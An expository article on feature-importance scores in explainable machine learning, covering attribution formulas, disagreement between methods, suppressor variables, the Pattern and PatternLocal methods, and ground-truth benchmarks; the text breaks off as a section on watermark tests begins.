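# What a feature-importance score must specify to count as an explanation

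## Feature-importance scores and what it means to interpret one

A feature-importance score is a number that expresses how much one input of a machine-learning model matters. Methods that compute these scores, called attribution methods, dominate explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make trained models understandable. Engineers use the scores to look for faults in a model, scientists use them to pick out genes that may contribute to a disease, and a bank's customer may want them to explain why the bank refused a loan. "Matters" means something different in each of these uses, so a score is informative only to someone who knows which meaning its formula captures.

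These models come from supervised learning, in which developers fit a function to recorded examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a neural network for intensive care. For each past patient, the hospital has recorded a list of characteristics $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_p)$, called features, such as age and pre-existing conditions, and an outcome $y$, called the target, which is death or survival. Training adjusts a function $f$ until $f(x)$ comes close to $y$ on these records, which make up the training data. The hospital can then apply $f$ to patients whose outcome nobody knows yet. The output $f(x)$ is easy to confuse with the target $y$, but $f(x)$ is a number that software computes and can change without changing what happens to the patient.

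A feature-importance score can be global, describing the model or the data as a whole, or local, describing one input to the model. If each input is a patient, age has one global score for all patients and a separate local score for each patient.

### Four common formulas

The simplest local score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ changes slightly and the other features stay put:

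$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

A gradient reflects only the immediate neighbourhood of $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 and would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that serves as the point of comparison, and accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to $x$:

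$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the flat function now gets a score of 1. The scores of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works by imitation. The software makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model $g$ to the outputs, with more weight on the copies that most resemble the original:

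$$\arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of the altered copy $z$, the vector $z'$ records which components are present in that copy, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. If $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the scores. If a model classifies a patient as having flu, LIME might give positive scores to "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative one to "no fatigue".

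The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Its use here requires a value function $v$, a rule that says what the model's output counts as when only the features in a set $S$ are known. The score of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

which averages the difference that feature $j$ makes on joining each possible group of other features. The formula leaves $v$ open. Researchers fill it in several ways, and the scores change with the choice.

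In a toy version of the intensive-care model, two of these formulas rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose the risk score is 0.02 times the patient's age plus 0.10 times the number of pre-existing conditions. The patient is 80 years old with one condition, and the baseline is a 50-year-old with none. The gradients are 0.02 for age and 0.10 for conditions, so conditions rank first. Integrated Gradients gives 0.02 × 30 = 0.60 to age and 0.10 to conditions, so age ranks first. Both calculations are exact, but they measure different quantities. The gradient is the change in risk score per extra year or per extra condition, so measuring age in decades would reverse its ranking. Integrated Gradients splits the 0.70 difference between the two patients' risk scores among the features.

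Two methods can divide the same change in output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from baseline to input, and only changes in the smaller feature affect the minimum. A Shapley calculation switches the features from baseline to input one at a time. The minimum rises only at the second switch, whichever feature that is, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

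### From a number to an interpretation

According to Haufe and colleagues, a mapping from features to real numbers is not an explanation until the numbers have a well-defined formal interpretation. They object that researchers usually design an algorithm first and then demonstrate it on datasets of their choosing, which leaves importance defined as whatever the algorithm computes. They propose a six-step process that begins instead with what users need to know. LIME is one of their examples of the usual practice, since Ribeiro and colleagues never specify which features would have been the correct ones to highlight. This is slightly harsh on LIME, which does minimise an explicit error, the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ near the input. But their concern remains, because even when $g$ fits $f$ well there, a doctor still does not know what to conclude about the patient from a coefficient on "headache".

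Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a vocabulary for this gap. They define a statistic of a function as any rule that takes a function $f$, a probability distribution $D$ over possible inputs and a single data point $x$, and returns a list of real numbers $F(f, D, x)$ of some fixed length. An importance score summarizes a function much as a mean summarizes a dataset. The definition is very broad. It covers gradients, LIME, Shapley values and a model's error rate, but also arbitrary quantities such as seven times the patient's age. In their terms, a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear.

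Bordt and colleagues compare importance scores with the p-value, a statistic of a dataset. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming that the null hypothesis is true (for example, that a drug has no effect). People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but a statistician can correct them by pointing to the right interpretation. Many importance scores have no agreed correct interpretation, so errors are more likely and harder to correct. Some explanation methods do better, and Bordt and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example. A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would receive a different prediction, so it shows what would have to change for that one data point, though not necessarily for others.

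Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal concept, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. The first is convergence, where independent formalizations turn out to be equivalent. This happened with several formalizations of computability, and it is good evidence that they describe the same concept. The second is derivation, which means listing the properties that any formalization should have and showing that only one candidate has them all.

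Defenders of importance scores can cite many uniqueness theorems. The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies a certain set of four axioms, once someone has fixed $v$. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) derives a different score from its own axioms. That score is the largest gain in predictive power that a feature brings to any group of other features. All of these theorems are sound and the resulting scores differ, so a derivation alone cannot show that its axioms suit the question someone is asking.

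Catav and colleagues give an example in which duplicating a feature changes the ranking. The target is true when $f_1$ is true and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is true, and the value function measures how much information a set of features carries about the target. The Shapley values are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three exact copies of $f_1$ to the data lowers its value to 0.15 and raises those of $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, since the four identical features share about 0.6 between them. But it would badly mislead a scientist who measured four related proteins because she suspected a single biological mechanism, since the extra measurements would push the most informative mechanism to the bottom of the ranking. The score that Catav and colleagues propose does not change when features are duplicated.

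### Questions about the model, the data and a single input

Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021) observed in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations* that the "responsibility" of a feature is ill-defined and depends on the task, and that attribution may concern either a model's predictions or the observed labels.

A question about the model function concerns only $f$, for example whether the intensive-care output would change if someone altered the entry for age and left every other entry as it was. Answering it requires access to the function but no patients. A question about the training data concerns the recorded relation between features and target, for example whether older patients in these records died more often, and can be answered without $f$. A question about a single input may concern either the world or the model, so calling a score "local" does not establish which of the two it is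 about. In the example from Catav and colleagues, the question is which places in a patient's CT scan are cancerous, and the model is only a tool for finding them. A loan applicant who asks why a lender's model turned down the application is asking how the model treated that case.

The answers can differ even in tiny examples. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider two features that always have the same value, with a target equal to that value. The models $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ and $f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ both predict the target perfectly in every case that can occur, but their gradients are (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) respectively. A score for the information each feature adds beyond the other would be zero for both, since either one makes the other redundant. Someone who used the gradients to learn about the data would reach a different conclusion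 depending on which model the developers happened to train.

This also happens without exact duplicates. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), a study of 24 datasets, found that models with identical predictive behaviour can receive substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly among models of the same family, such as tree-based models, and less strongly across families.

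Answering questions about interventions requires still more than the function and the records. In another example from Raskutti and colleagues, $X$ affects $M$ and $M$ affects $Y$. Once $M$ is known, $X$ adds nothing to a prediction of $Y$, although changing $X$ would change $Y$. A drug that prevents death solely by raising blood pressure is an example. Given the blood pressure reading, the drug could correctly score zero for added information, but a doctor who stopped giving it for that reason would harm patients.

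Haufe and colleagues describe three people who might consult an importance score. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. A physician wants to be sure that a clinical model does not rely on confounded features, which are linked to the outcome through a common cause and have no biological relevance. A developer wants to know every feature a model uses in order to drop the rest.

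Suppose a method's score were nonzero exactly when $f$ uses a feature. This would answer the developer's question, but not the regulator's or the physician's. A hiring model might use sex because it carries information about work performance in the training data, or because it is a suppressor variable that helps to cancel irrelevant variation in another feature, and the score could be the same in both cases. The physician needs to know whether a feature is a cause of the illness, an effect of it or a product of confounding, which depends on the process that generated the data. Different processes can produce identical functions, so no calculation on $f$ alone can distinguish these possibilities. Haufe and colleagues therefore seem right to conclude that no single explanation can answer all three questions, and better methods of inspecting $f$ would not change this.

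### Disagreement between popular methods

If the popular methods all measured the same thing, they should at least roughly agree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into disagreements between methods, and 24 of whom considered the raw values from different methods incomparable. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and Krishna and colleagues based their measures of agreement on these comparisons.

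They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and four based on gradients, including Integrated Gradients. One dataset, COMPAS, has seven features describing criminal defendants, with a label for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for at least some defendants. On news articles, where the features are words, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both worked with whole segments of an image, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, when they were compared pixel by pixel.

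Sampling noise probably explains little of this divergence, because the team ran the sampling methods to convergence or with far more samples than earlier work recommended. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot all be formalizing the same intuitive concept, and they contrast this with computability, where different formal definitions converged. Their inference is sound, but it leaves open whether one method is right and the others wrong. Krishna and colleagues lean towards that view when they suggest that complex models make it harder for methods to produce "the true explanation". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, think the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, since each follows from its own mathematical choices.

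The toy risk score supports the second view, at least for some disagreements. One interviewee recalled a loan denial for which one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another a negative one, and called this "a clear disagreement". The toy score can produce the same pattern. For a 40-year-old in intensive care, with the same 50-year-old baseline as before, the gradient for age is +0.02, because being older would raise the risk score. Integrated Gradients gives −0.20, because this patient is younger than the baseline patient. Both numbers are correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that the choice of baseline can strongly affect the result, so a single method can also give different scores.

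Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence that either one answers a user's question. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, may match on images largely because both perturb the same segments.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle conflicting explanations. They report that 86% use ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do, but that figure is based on only 14 people, all of whom had met the problem in their own work. Seven chose by personal preference, for reasons such as ease of implementation, good documentation or how recently a method had appeared, none of which depends on what the person wanted to find out. Another five had no clear way of deciding.

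### What a score must state

Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they sort local methods by technical choices such as the value function, the baseline and the path between baseline and input. Someone who wants to act on a score needs those choices in the form of a statement about what the number means. Such a statement has six parts:

- The quantity explained. This could be the model's output for one patient, its average error over many patients, or death itself.
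- The object it concerns, which may be the model function, the training data, a single input or some combination of them.
- The comparison. A prediction can be high relative to a chosen baseline patient, to the average patient or to a slightly altered version of the same patient.
- What is held fixed. When one feature changes, the others may keep this patient's values, take the baseline's values or vary as they do in the records. If the score comes from removing a feature, it also matters whether the developers retrain the model afterwards.
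- The conclusions it permits when it is zero, positive or large. Integrated Gradients gives zero to any feature that the function ignores, but as Raskutti and colleagues note, it can also give zero to a feature that the function uses, if positive and negative slopes cancel along the path.
- The assumptions behind those conclusions, such as that the features are statistically independent or that one of them can change while the rest do not.

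The model's risk score for the 80-year-old patient is 0.70 higher than for a 50-year-old without pre-existing conditions. The score of 0.60 for age would then mean that 0.60 of that difference comes from the 30 years between them. Because the toy model adds its two terms, this amount is the same whichever feature changes first. We can't conclude from it whether older patients in the records died more often, or what any treatment would do.

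## A classifier that needs an input unrelated to its target

A suppressor variable is a feature that is statistically unrelated to the target but improves a model's predictions by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so the same reading can be high for one patient and ordinary for an older one. A good model would therefore correct each reading for age.

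Most popular attribution methods give suppressor variables nonzero scores. A doctor who saw a high score for age would probably conclude that the disease becomes more or less common with age, which is false here. But the model does respond to the entry for age, so the score is not obviously wrong. In a problem with only two features, we can work out exactly what each method measures.

### The optimal weights

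Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the following problem, which goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and co-workers:

$$\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{a}Z + \mathbf{H}, \qquad Y = Z, \qquad \mathbf{a} = (1, 0)^\top$$

Here $Z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $\mathbf{H}$ is Gaussian noise whose two components have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The features are $X_1 = Y + H_1$, a noisy reading of the target, and $X_2 = H_2$, which is only noise but is correlated with the noise in $X_1$.

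Since the noise has the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes, the classifier with the lowest error rate is linear. It predicts $Y = 1$ when $w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2$ is positive, and its weights are proportional to the inverse of $\Sigma$ times the difference between the class means, which are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$:

$$\mathbf{w} \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{s_1^2 s_2^2 (1-c^2)}\begin{pmatrix}s_2^2\\-c\,s_1 s_2\end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix}1\\-c\,s_1/s_2\end{pmatrix}$$

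Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no classification, so Wilming and colleagues scale the vector to length 1:

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With $c = 0.8$ and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, $c\,s_1/s_2$ is about 1.01 and the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The feature independent of the target gets the slightly larger weight in absolute value.

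The classifier needs $X_2$ because $1.01\,X_2$ is the best available estimate of the noise in $X_1$. Subtracting this estimate from $X_1$ lowers the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises the share of correct classifications from about 87% to about 97%. A classifier using only $X_2$ would be right half the time.

The imbalance can be larger. With $c = -0.8$ and variances of 1 and 0.15, the weights of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.44 and 0.90, and Wilming and colleagues warn that a user might take $X_2$ to be twice as important as $X_1$. This comparison depends on the units of measurement. If the user multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, a common correction, $X_1$ always gets the larger score in this problem, because $\alpha\sqrt{1+s_1^2}$ is larger than $\alpha|c|s_1$. But no choice of units makes the weight of $X_2$ zero unless $c$ is zero.

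### Changing the world and changing the entry

Haufe and colleagues also use a simpler example, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, in which $X_2$ is again independent of $Y$. The model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ recovers the target exactly. Suppose the target $Y$ is 5 throughout and $X_2$ starts at 2, so $X_1$ is 3 and the output is 5. If an event in the world raises $X_2$ to 3, then $X_1$ falls to 2 and the output stays at 5. If someone instead changes the model's input for $X_2$ from 2 to 3 and leaves its input for $X_1$ at 3, the output rises to 6.

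The gradient for $X_2$ is 1, which is the correct effect of changing the value entered for $X_2$ but wrong for a change in $X_2$ in the world, which has an effect of 0 on the output. In the blood pressure example, the first change is a clerk entering the wrong date of birth, and the second is a patient growing older.

In the Gaussian problem, the effect of changing $X_2$ depends on where the noise correlation comes from. If $X_2$ contaminates $X_1$ directly, raising $X_2$ by 1 also raises $X_1$ by 1.01, and the two effects on the output cancel. If both features pick up noise from a common source, raising $X_2$ by 1 leaves $X_1$ unchanged, and the output falls by 0.71. Both mechanisms produce the same data and the same optimal classifier, so the mechanism can't be identified from the records or the weights. As Haufe and colleagues point out, $Y$ would not change in either case. Changing $X_1$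 would not change $Y$ either, because $X_1$ is a consequence of $Y$, not a cause.

### The statistical association property

Wilming, Haufe and their co-workers propose a minimum requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

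Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and the right-hand side means that $X_j$ and $Y$ are not independent. With a finite dataset, "nonzero" means significantly different from zero. The requirement places no condition on features that score zero, so a useless method that scored every feature zero would satisfy it. The requirement concerns association, not causation, so it permits a high score for $X_1$ in both examples.

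Wilming and colleagues inserted the optimal classifier into each method's formula to find out which methods have the property. The table gives the results for $c = 0.8$ and variances of 0.8 and 0.5. The input is (1.5, 0.5), for which the classifier estimates the noise in $X_1$ at 0.51. Permutation importance, deletion and Pattern are global scores, so they do not depend on the input.

| Method | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
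|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Shapley value, marginal expectation | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Shapley value, conditional expectation | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Permutation importance (increase in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Deletion (increase in squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

Several other methods fail too. LIME fits a linear model to a function that is already linear, so its coefficients are roughly proportional to the weights. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as one feature varies, has a slope of −0.71 for $X_2$. The nearest counterfactual input lies in the direction of the weight vector, so it changes $X_2$ by slightly more than $X_1$. Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes a neural network's output backwards through its layers. According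 to earlier work they cite, LRP reduces to the weights when the model is linear.

The Shapley value of $X_2$ depends on the value function. One common choice, the marginal expectation, averages the output over the unknown feature's overall distribution. The score of $X_2$ is then its weight times its value. The conditional expectation instead averages over the unknown feature's distribution given the known feature. Knowing only $X_2$ then leaves the expected output at zero. But learning $X_2$ when $X_1$ is already known does change the expected output, and the Shapley value averages the two cases, so the score is nonzero.

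Wilming and colleagues also tried a value function based on explained variance, which multiplies each known feature's weight by its correlation with the target and adds up the products. Here $X_2$ scores exactly zero, because its correlation with the target is zero. When they used a separately trained model for each set of features, the score was nonzero again. (Causal Shapley values, which also draw on knowledge of what affects what, are a further variant.)

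A single counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks the property, but a method that gives $X_2$ a score of zero in this problem might still fail in another.

The methods that give a zero use the distribution of the training data, which cannot be determined from the model function alone. Consider a second problem in which $X_1 = 0.70\,Y + H_1$ and $X_2 = -0.71\,Y + H_2$, where the noise terms are independent and have equal variance. The optimal weights are again 0.70 and −0.71, but $X_2$ is the more informative feature. A method that computes its scores only from the function and the input must return the same scores in both problems. It will either give a nonzero score to the unrelated feature in the first problem or give a zero to the best predictor in the second.

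### Tests that delete features

Researchers often check an explanation by deleting the features with the highest scores and measuring how much worse the model performs. If performance drops sharply, they call the explanation faithful. Pixel flipping, a well-known test of this kind, removes or obscures parts of an image.

Setting the weight of $X_2$ to zero in the optimal classifier raises the mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.48 and lowers the accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling the values of $X_2$ among the records lowers the accuracy further, to about 81%, because the classifier then subtracts the wrong noise. Some tests retrain the model after each deletion, but this does not recover the lost accuracy, because the best classifier without $X_2$ is also 87% accurate. An explanation that gives $X_2$ a high score would therefore pass all three tests, and one that gives it a score of zero would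 seem to have missed an important input.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that these tests share the limitations of the methods they are supposed to evaluate. This seems right, because permutation importance is a deletion test and Shapley values also compare outputs with and without a feature. Agreement between such a score and one of these tests shows that both measure a similar kind of dependence on the input, but it isn't evidence that the feature is related to the target.

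### Whether a nonzero score is a mistake

A defender of the usual methods can reply that the classifier does use $X_2$, and that a score of zero would hide this. An engineer responsible for the sensor that records $X_2$ needs to know that a fault could lower accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. A zero would also mislead a developer who wants to drop unneeded inputs.

The critics accept part of this. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish the features that influence the model's output, here both $X_1$ and $X_2$, from those associated with the target, here only $X_1$. They recommend the second set as the standard because they believe that people who receive an explanation usually assume such an association. This is a claim about human readers, so a mathematical example cannot establish it.

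The objection succeeds for questions about the model function, because the gradient of −0.71 correctly describes how the output responds to a small change in the entry for $X_2$. Haufe and colleagues go too far if they mean that every legitimate use of a score requires the statistical association property. But most of the uses they discuss do require it, including a doctor's check of a diagnosis against medical knowledge and a scientist's search for new risk factors, so the objection does not justify using the gradient for them.

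Even saying that a model "uses" a feature requires care. In the example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, the formula gives $X_2$ a weight of 1, but the output equals $Y$ and is statistically independent of $X_2$. A hiring model could likewise include sex in its formula and still produce outputs that are statistically independent of sex.

### The Pattern method

The Pattern method, which Haufe and co-workers introduced in 2014 for linear models, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For the optimal classifier, the score of $X_2$ is

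$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,\, w_1X_1 + w_2X_2) = w_1\,c\,s_1s_2 + w_2\,s_2^2 = \alpha\,c\,s_1s_2 - \alpha\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0$$

The same calculation for $X_1$ gives $\alpha\,(1 + s_1^2(1-c^2))$, or about 0.91. The weights specify how to compute the output from the features, while the covariances measure how each feature varies with the output. The classifier has removed from $X_1$ everything that $X_2$ could predict, so the output no longer varies with $X_2$.

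The Pattern score of $X_2$ is zero here because the classifier has the optimal weights. If training had stopped with a weight of −0.50 for $X_2$ instead of −0.71, the output would still contain some of the noise and the score would be about 0.11, even though $X_2$ would still be unrelated to the target. Real models are rarely optimal and learn from limited data, so a small nonzero score can be a sign of incomplete noise removal.

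Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near the input of interest, such as the one LIME produces. This approximation has weights $\mathbf{w}$ and output $\tilde{y} = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$. The method then takes the training data, gives more weight to examples near the input, and computes

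$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate when there are few examples nearby. The formula uses $\tilde{y}$ and not the recorded target because Gjølbye and colleagues want to explain the model and not the task.

PatternLocal needs representative training data around each input it explains. It also needs each feature to mean roughly the same thing in every example. Brain scans taken from a standard angle meet this condition fairly well, but in ordinary photographs the same pixel may show a face in one picture and the sky in another.

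The other extension concerns generalised additive models, which compute a separate curve $f_i(x_i)$ for each feature and add up the results, sometimes together with terms for pairs of features. Many people regard these models as interpretable because anyone can plot the curves. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, point out that the curve of a suppressor variable is not flat, so the plot can suggest a relationship with the target that does not exist. Their method, PatternGAM, replaces the feature in the Pattern formula with its curve:

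$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_i(X_i),\, g(\hat{y})\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(\hat{y})\big)}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $g$ converts it to the scale on which the curves add up. Because the scale of a curve is arbitrary, they also fit a logistic regression with that curve as its only input and plot the rescaled curve. The method applies only to models with this additive structure.

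Clark and colleagues studied a model that predicts deaths from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. They found that the model used one feature that was uninformative about mortality. It used another, somewhat informative feature in the direction opposite to its actual relationship with mortality, so anyone who read that feature's original curve as a risk profile would have got the sign wrong.

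### Features that are informative only together

The statistical association property applies to features one at a time, which is a problem when only a combination of features is informative about the target. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, that each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that $Y = X_1 X_2$. Someone who knows only one of the features has a 50% chance of guessing $Y$, but someone who knows both can determine it exactly. Each feature is independent of the target, so a method with the property must score both zero. The original Pattern formula also scores both zero, because the covariance of each feature with the output $f(x) = x_1x_2$ is zero.

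Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate PatternLocal with an example of this kind. They draw two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a disturbance $d$ independently from normal distributions centred on zero, and define

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1s_2)$$

An optimal classifier can use the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which removes the disturbance from both signals. In a smoothed version of this function, the gradient with respect to $x_3$ is generally not zero. PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of zero and keeps the local weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$. This calculation holds exactly only if the method weights the training data almost equally instead of concentrating on a small neighbourhood.

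This result is sensible, but it does not satisfy the statistical association property. In this example $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of $y$, just as $x_3$ is, yet PatternLocal gives them nonzero scores. Only $x_3$ contains neither of the two signals, which is a fact about how the data were generated.

Replacing the property with a test for whether a feature adds information once the others are known would not help either. In the product example, $X_2$ is independent of $Y$ but becomes informative once $X_1$ is known, and the same is true of the suppressor variable in the Gaussian problem. A user who wants to count $X_2$ but not the suppressor needs a further criterion, such as which features contain the signal.

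### Benchmarks with known informative features

With real data, researchers usually don't know which features are informative. They can get around this by generating images and placing the informative pixels themselves. Haufe co-authored all the benchmark studies below and helped develop the Pattern methods that do well in several of them, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths. Each dataset has 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that distinguishes the two classes is a pair of blobs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covers the whole image. Pixels in the upper right can therefore help a classifier remove the distractor from the upper left, but they contain no information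 about the class.

The team trained linear classifiers and measured how well each method's scores separated informative from uninformative pixels. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance. At the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost perfect, Pattern and three related methods came close to an AUROC of 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, and SHAP (a family of Shapley approximations) and LRP were in between. Permutation importance and LRP gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

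This comparison could penalise a method for leaving out informative pixels that the classifier never used, so the team also measured precision among only the highest-scoring pixels. The methods ranked similarly. However, the best methods for single images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produced maps that closely matched their averages over the whole dataset and hardly resembled the individual image. The maps correctly located the class signal in the data but revealed little about why the classifier had judged a particular image as it did.

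XAI-TRIS, a later benchmark from the same group, includes nonlinear tasks. Its images contain four-block shapes, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, one class has a T-shaped piece and the other an L-shaped piece, each in a fixed position. Other tasks move and rotate the pieces, multiply them with the background, or make the class depend on whether the two pieces have the same sign. The background noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed. *EXACT* (2024) explains that smoothing creates suppressor variables, because a pixel just outside a piece then shares noise with pixels inside it. Established attribution methods did not consistently highlight the pieces, and simple edge detectors, which do not use the model, sometimes did better.

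In the task with the two signs, the pixels of both pieces count as informative. But if the two possible sign combinations in each class are equally common, each of these pixels by itself is independent of the class. The benchmark's correct answers therefore include pixels that the statistical association property excludes, and a method that strictly satisfied the property would fail the task.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on a version of XAI-TRIS with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. It clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on the sign task and on the task with moving pieces, except that edge detectors matched or beat it on the moving-pieces task with smoothed noise. In a separate experiment on the sign task, the team gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal remained stable while every other method got worse, which supports the claim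 that it reduces the effect of suppressor variables.

These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would work in practice. The team tuned each method's settings against the known answers on a separate set of images, and a user with a real model has no such answers. PatternLocal also had four settings to tune, while several competitors had none.

PatternLocal's results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the importance would have to move across the image, on average, to land on the lesions. When they included all the scores, the distance was 0.166 for PatternLocal and 0.101 for Integrated Gradients, so PatternLocal was worse. When they kept only scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, the distances were 0.102 and 0.166, so PatternLocal was better. They consider the second comparison more realistic because people tend to look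 only at the most prominent regions. But even with that cutoff, 83% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied greatly from scan to scan.

If correlated noise causes the trouble, removing the correlations before training might prevent it. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five transformations, most of which make all features uncorrelated and give them equal variance. The study applied 16 attribution methods to models trained on the transformed XAI-TRIS images. With the three best transformations, average performance came close to the level for independent noise, though the improvement varied considerably between methods and models.

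The same team also analysed the two-feature Gaussian problem, where partial regression was the only one of the five transformations that gave the second feature a weight of zero. On the images, it was among the least effective. Its success with two features is also less impressive than it sounds, because it moves the suppressor variable into the new first feature. Partial regression replaces $X_1$ with what remains after subtracting the part that $X_2$ can predict, which is exactly the $X_1 - 1.01\,X_2$ that the optimal classifier computes. The new second feature is $X_2$ minus a multiple of $X_1$, so it is now associated with the target, yet its weight is zero. Anyone who applied the new scores to the original features would be mistaken about both.

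### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In a well-known success story for attribution methods, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that a classifier had partly relied on to recognise horses. Researchers took this as a sign that LRP had revealed what the model had learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether LRP and similar methods would also highlight a watermark from which the model had learned nothing.

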